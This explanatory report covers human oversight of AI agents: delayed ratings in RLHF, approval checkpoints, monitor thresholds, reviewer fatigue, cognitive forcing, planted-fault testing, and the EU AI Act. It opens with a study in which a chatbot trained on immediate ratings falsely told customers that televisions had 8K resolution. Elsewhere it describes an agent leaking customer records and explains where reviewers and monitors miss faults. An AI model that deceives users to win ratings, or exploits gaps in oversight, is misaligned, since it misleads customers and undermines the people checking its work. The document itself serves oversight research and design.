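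Training a chatbot with RLHF on ratings given straight after the conversation steadily increased customers' satisfaction while making their purchases worse. The average score for the purchases fell below zero, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had that resolution when none did.

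Liang and colleagues then had another language model simulate what happened after each purchase, including whether the product met the customer's needs, and collected the ratings only afterward. Satisfaction and the quality of purchases now rose together, and the average score became positive. When asked about the same televisions, the chatbot truthfully said that none had 8K resolution.

The simulation does not have to be perfect. A false claim can raise a customer's hopes, but the chatbot gains nothing by making it because the claim does not affect the simulated product that arrives. The chatbot trained on later ratings also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while the one trained on immediate ratings did worse than it had before training.

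The customers and raters in the training were language models, which may be easier or harder to mislead than people. The chatbots were small, and whether a television has 8K resolution is an unusually clear question. In an online study by Liang and colleagues, real people made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained on later ratings. This supports the method, but the study tested the finished chatbot, not whether real raters could have trained it.

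Delaying a rating helps only with faults that show up in the outcome. If a developer waited to rate her agent's checkout code until a simulated customer asked for a refund, she would discover that the agent had misunderstood refunds. But if the agent had copied customer records into a public folder, she would still give it a good rating unless the simulation included someone who found them. She would learn about the copying sooner from a record of the agent's commands.

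## What makes fast oversight work better, and how can its quality be measured?

A rater can sometimes wait to see the outcome, but a developer whose agent is about to delete a database has to decide beforehand. Designers can make her decision easier in several ways. Most of these also take some of her attention, so designers have to check that each one saves more attention than it takes.

### Fewer checkpoints in better places

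An agent that asks for approval only for its plan and for irreversible steps might send four requests an hour instead of forty, so the developer could spend ten times as long on each. Users already reject plans far more often than single actions, and refusing an irreversible step prevents damage that no later review could repair.

People seem to intervene often in most deployed systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 such systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, though that figure doesn't measure how carefully people checked the systems' work.

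A plan checkpoint works only if people read the plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks together with the resulting drafts. Four read the plan first, five focused on the draft and three used the plan only for reference. People may take a plan more seriously when there is no draft yet, which is a reason to ask them to review it before the work begins.

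The main drawback is that nobody reviews what the agent does between checkpoints. The agent may depart from its plan, or take an irreversible step that the designer forgot to list. The list should include deleting a file that has no backup and emailing customer records to a stranger. A program could compare the agent's actions with the plan and ask the developer again when they differ, but someone would have to decide how large a difference should trigger the question.

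### Undo, delays and safe stops

Undo removes the need for many checkpoints, as in the experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built. However, keeping old versions of files takes storage, and undo cannot retrieve information the agent has already sent out.

Delaying outgoing messages can help because it leaves time to cancel them, as when an email program holds each message for ten minutes. But extra time improves a decision only while new evidence arrives, so a delay is most useful if a slower, more thorough check runs during it.

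Waiting can also be dangerous, for example when an agent is repairing a hospital's failing server. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay would do more harm than letting the action through. It adds that a gate becomes optional under pressure if its exceptions leave no lasting record.

Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. If it is moving customer accounts between databases, an instant halt may leave some accounts in both and others in neither. To stop safely, the agent needs points where it can pause with everything consistent, or a way to restore the earlier state, and engineers have to build and test these in advance. Zhu and Cai recommend widening an agent's authority only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover safely. They offer this as an untested rule of thumb.

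### A limited budget of attention

Even with fewer checkpoints, there may be more to review than time allows. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking at borderline cases, or at the kinds of answer the AI often marked badly. These were workshops about people's experiences, so they don't show which approach caught more errors.

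A calculation shows how much the choice of which actions to check can matter. Suppose a developer can check 30 actions a day, at two minutes each. Her agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and she recognises 80% of the harmful actions she checks. Her automated monitor has a d′ of about 2.9, the same as the red light in the earlier example.

| How she chooses 30 actions | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions she stops |
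|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| At random from 59 flags (the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions) | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| All 30 flags after raising the threshold (it flags 82%) | 8.2 | 6.6 |

With the higher threshold, the monitor misses more harmful actions, but the developer stops nearly twice as many because she has time to check every flag. The best threshold depends on how much time she has, as well as how much harm misses and false alarms do. This assumes that flagged actions go ahead if she doesn't get to them. If they stay blocked, the lower threshold is safer but leaves about 24 harmless actions blocked each day.

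*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites 2025 research in which targeted escalation, which sends only selected cases to a person, detected about 15% more than blanket review at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed that the first system required about a third more human review.

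The developer in the calculation stays equally careful all day, which is unrealistic. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. A language model scored the risk of 125 coding-agent actions, and the system sent those scoring above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%.

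| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the simulated reviewer every action was worse than letting about a third through unseen. But no person took part, and Turan says clearly that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. In the formula, the reviewer also never recovers after a break. Two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking in Turan's judgment, far more than in ordinary work. The simulation supports limiting escalation, but its 64% figure is not a reliable guide for other systems.

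### Evidence from outside the agent

Choosing the right cases helps little if the evidence about them comes from the agent being checked. Zhu and Cai argue that a check should compare the state of the world with the user's request, rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. For the checkout page, that means looking up a test refund in the payment company's records. The plant at Three Mile Island needed a sensor on the valve itself for the same reason.

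Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in ten. In an earlier example, its own report of success lowered the chance of a misunderstanding only to 9.3%. If an independent test fails on 80% of the misunderstood jobs and 2% of the others, a pass lowers the chance to 2.2%. These rates are invented, and the test would do much worse if its designer shared the agent's misunderstanding.

Each independent check takes work to build and maintain, so it makes sense to start with the results that would do the most harm if wrong. The check also needs its own access to the records, because a log that the agent can edit is no more independent than the agent's own report.

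A short summary can be useful if each claim links to its evidence. Links make checking faster, and a 15-second check is worth making for much smaller risks than a two-minute one. However, the redesigned trace did not raise the detection rate, even though it made evidence easy to reach. Links work best when they lead to something the agent did not write and when the summary marks which claims are guesses, since people tend to follow the links they are given.

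### Asking for a judgment first

Another remedy is to have people reach their own view before they see the AI's answer, so that they have something to compare it with. Designs that interrupt people in this way are called cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing designs with photographs of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people.

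| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by having the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. An overseer whose main job is to catch errors might accept that trade.

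Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could easily pick one that is worse for oversight. The participants were online workers paid for a 15-minute session, and Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that such workers have little reason to review advice properly, so professionals may gain less from forcing.

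Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation so they had to work out the rest. This reduced overreliance in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting text. But *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

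In the main experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, which is the test closest to agent oversight, 214 people reviewed five AI plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about each plan's assumptions, and another considered what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

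People who answered the assumption questions accepted fewer errors than those who answered the what-if questions, but no group's difference from the control group was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumption questions than with no questions. The paper recommends the assumption questions for reducing overreliance, which is a stronger claim than its results support. Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question most helpful, although it did not make them significantly more accurate.

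Forcing also takes time. A developer could reasonably predict the effect of one database deletion before seeing the agent's explanation, but she would not do so forty times an hour. Forcing therefore suits the few decisions that remain after a designer has removed the routine ones.

### One person with several agents

A developer who runs several agents has to divide her attention among them. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich introduced in 2003, to estimate how many robots one person can operate:

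fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone + time it needs attention) ÷ time it needs attention

If an agent can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, fan-out is (9 + 1) ÷ 1, or ten agents. The developer would give each agent a minute in turn and return to the first just as it needed attention again.

Ten is a maximum because agents do not need attention at evenly spaced times. In a standard queueing model, both times vary at random around their averages, and an agent stops until the developer gets to it. With ten agents, each would wait an average of two minutes for its minute of attention, and two or three would be stopped at any moment. With five agents, the average wait falls to half a minute. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula for this reason in their research on operators of uncrewed aircraft.

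Switching between agents also takes time. If the developer needs an extra minute to remember what an agent was doing, each visit takes two minutes and fan-out falls to 5.5. If she also wants to read everything the agent wrote, a visit might take ten minutes, since an average Claude Code turn takes about that long to read. Fan-out would then be 1.9, so she could not keep even two agents busy.

The result therefore depends on what counts as enough attention. In robotics, the time alone ends when the robot's performance falls below an acceptable level, and an operator can usually see that a robot is stuck, but a coding agent with a silent fault looks as productive as before. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep working, which may be many more than she can oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people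 can review, and warns that this can begin long before any visible failure.

### Planting faults to measure detection

A manager cannot tell from a developer's approval rate whether the developer has too many agents to oversee. The developer's confidence is also poor evidence, because people often feel sure about work in which they have missed a defect. Yet 74% of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied rely mainly on human evaluation.

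A more direct method is to plant faults among the real cases and count how many the overseer catches. If she catches 30 of 50, her observed detection rate is 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. At one planted fault per working day, even that rough estimate takes ten weeks, so measuring a team is more practical than measuring an individual.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults a reviewer misses. If she catches 60% of the planted faults and finds 12 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 20 real faults, and she missed about 8. Software testers have used this reasoning for decades. It works only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, and they are usually harder to find.

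Measuring oversight requires a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate, because someone who refuses every action catches every fault. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that in baggage screening, every alarm leads to a second search of the bag, which can show whether the alarm was false. When people oversee an AI agent, their employer can have someone else independently recheck a sample of the actions they refused. The employer can then use both rates to calculate d′ and see whether a new interface has improved people's judgment or only made them refuse more.

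### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted faults for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener does not know in advance which threats are fake. She sees threats more often as a result, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets. She also learns whether she found each fake threat, feedback she almost never gets with real ones.

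*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that European Union rules lead many airports to retrain screeners whose detection rate for fake threats falls below a minimum. Those screeners must pass a test before they return to work. Earlier studies found that screeners detected about 80% to 90% of fake threats, and the rate at the airport in this study was 88%.

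Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images for realism. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. In some, the threat passed through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. A screener can score a hit by noticing a bomb that seems to float, even if they couldn't find a well-hidden one. The researchers still think the method serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

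Fortune (2015) reported much worse results from undercover tests in the United States, where government testers posing as passengers got weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, an officer patted down a tester and missed the fake explosive taped to his back. These attempts tested the whole checkpoint against people determined to beat it, so the 4% detection rate is not comparable with the 88% for projected images. The tests do show that a good score on planted images does not prove good security. The results of a later round are secret, according to the government inspector Roth, so the public cannot tell whether detection improved.

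### Planting faults in an agent's work

An employer could use the same method to test people who oversee AI agents. Anthropic's planted-command study did this with paid testers, but ongoing tests at work would raise further problems.

A planted fault must be harmless if the overseer misses it. A gun projected onto the scan of a bag is not actually in the bag, and the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study never ran. A defect planted in a program is harder to contain because another developer or agent may build on the faulty code before anyone removes it. The test therefore needs a separate copy of the project or a reliable way to block the release.

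Realistic tests are harder to design for AI oversight than for airport screening. A gun looks much the same in any bag, but whether an action is dangerous may depend on what the user meant several messages earlier. Blatantly dangerous commands are the easiest to plant, but a good detection rate for those is little evidence that reviewers will catch subtle misunderstandings. The correct answer can also be contentious, and a test is unfair if competent reviewers would disagree about it. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one, though models playing roles are weak evidence about people.

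Planting faults also raises the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people catch a larger share of faults when faults are more common. A rate from a week with many planted faults will therefore be too high for an ordinary week. Planting faults at a steady, low rate avoids this and may keep people alert, but it uses some of their time for real cases. They may also start to treat a real warning as another test, or feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. They should resent the tests less if the employer tells them that tests occur, gives them prompt feedback and uses the results to improve the interface before blaming anyone.

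### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but it doesn't require anyone to measure that oversight in this way. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

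Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent errors, since teaching students about the bias did not reduce their omission errors.

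For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is sensible because two people who decide together can share a mistake. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent that repairs a shop's checkout page would probably not count as high-risk, so its user may not get these protections on either date.

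### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore fail to protect the public, and that they can do harm because they make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong.

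Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it. This would move the burden of proof from the human overseer to the agency.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this argument, and warn that badly designed oversight can leave people with responsibility but no real power to prevent harm. But their framework suggests that review of single decisions can be combined with slower layers of oversight. For example, a radiologist corrects one report, a developer looks for patterns across thousands of reports and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can order changes. The slower layers can find faults that nobody could see in a single case. The person who reviews single decisions is still worth keeping, even if she misses many errors, because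 without her, someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit may have nobody to ask for an exception.

This reply works only if the additional layers do more than add signatures, and Green's demand for evidence applies to them too. An agency could gather some of that evidence before adopting a system by planting faults for reviewers to find. If reviewers caught only 14% of the serious errors in a realistic test, the agency could still keep them to hear appeals, but it would have to show that the system was safe enough without relying on them to catch its mistakes.
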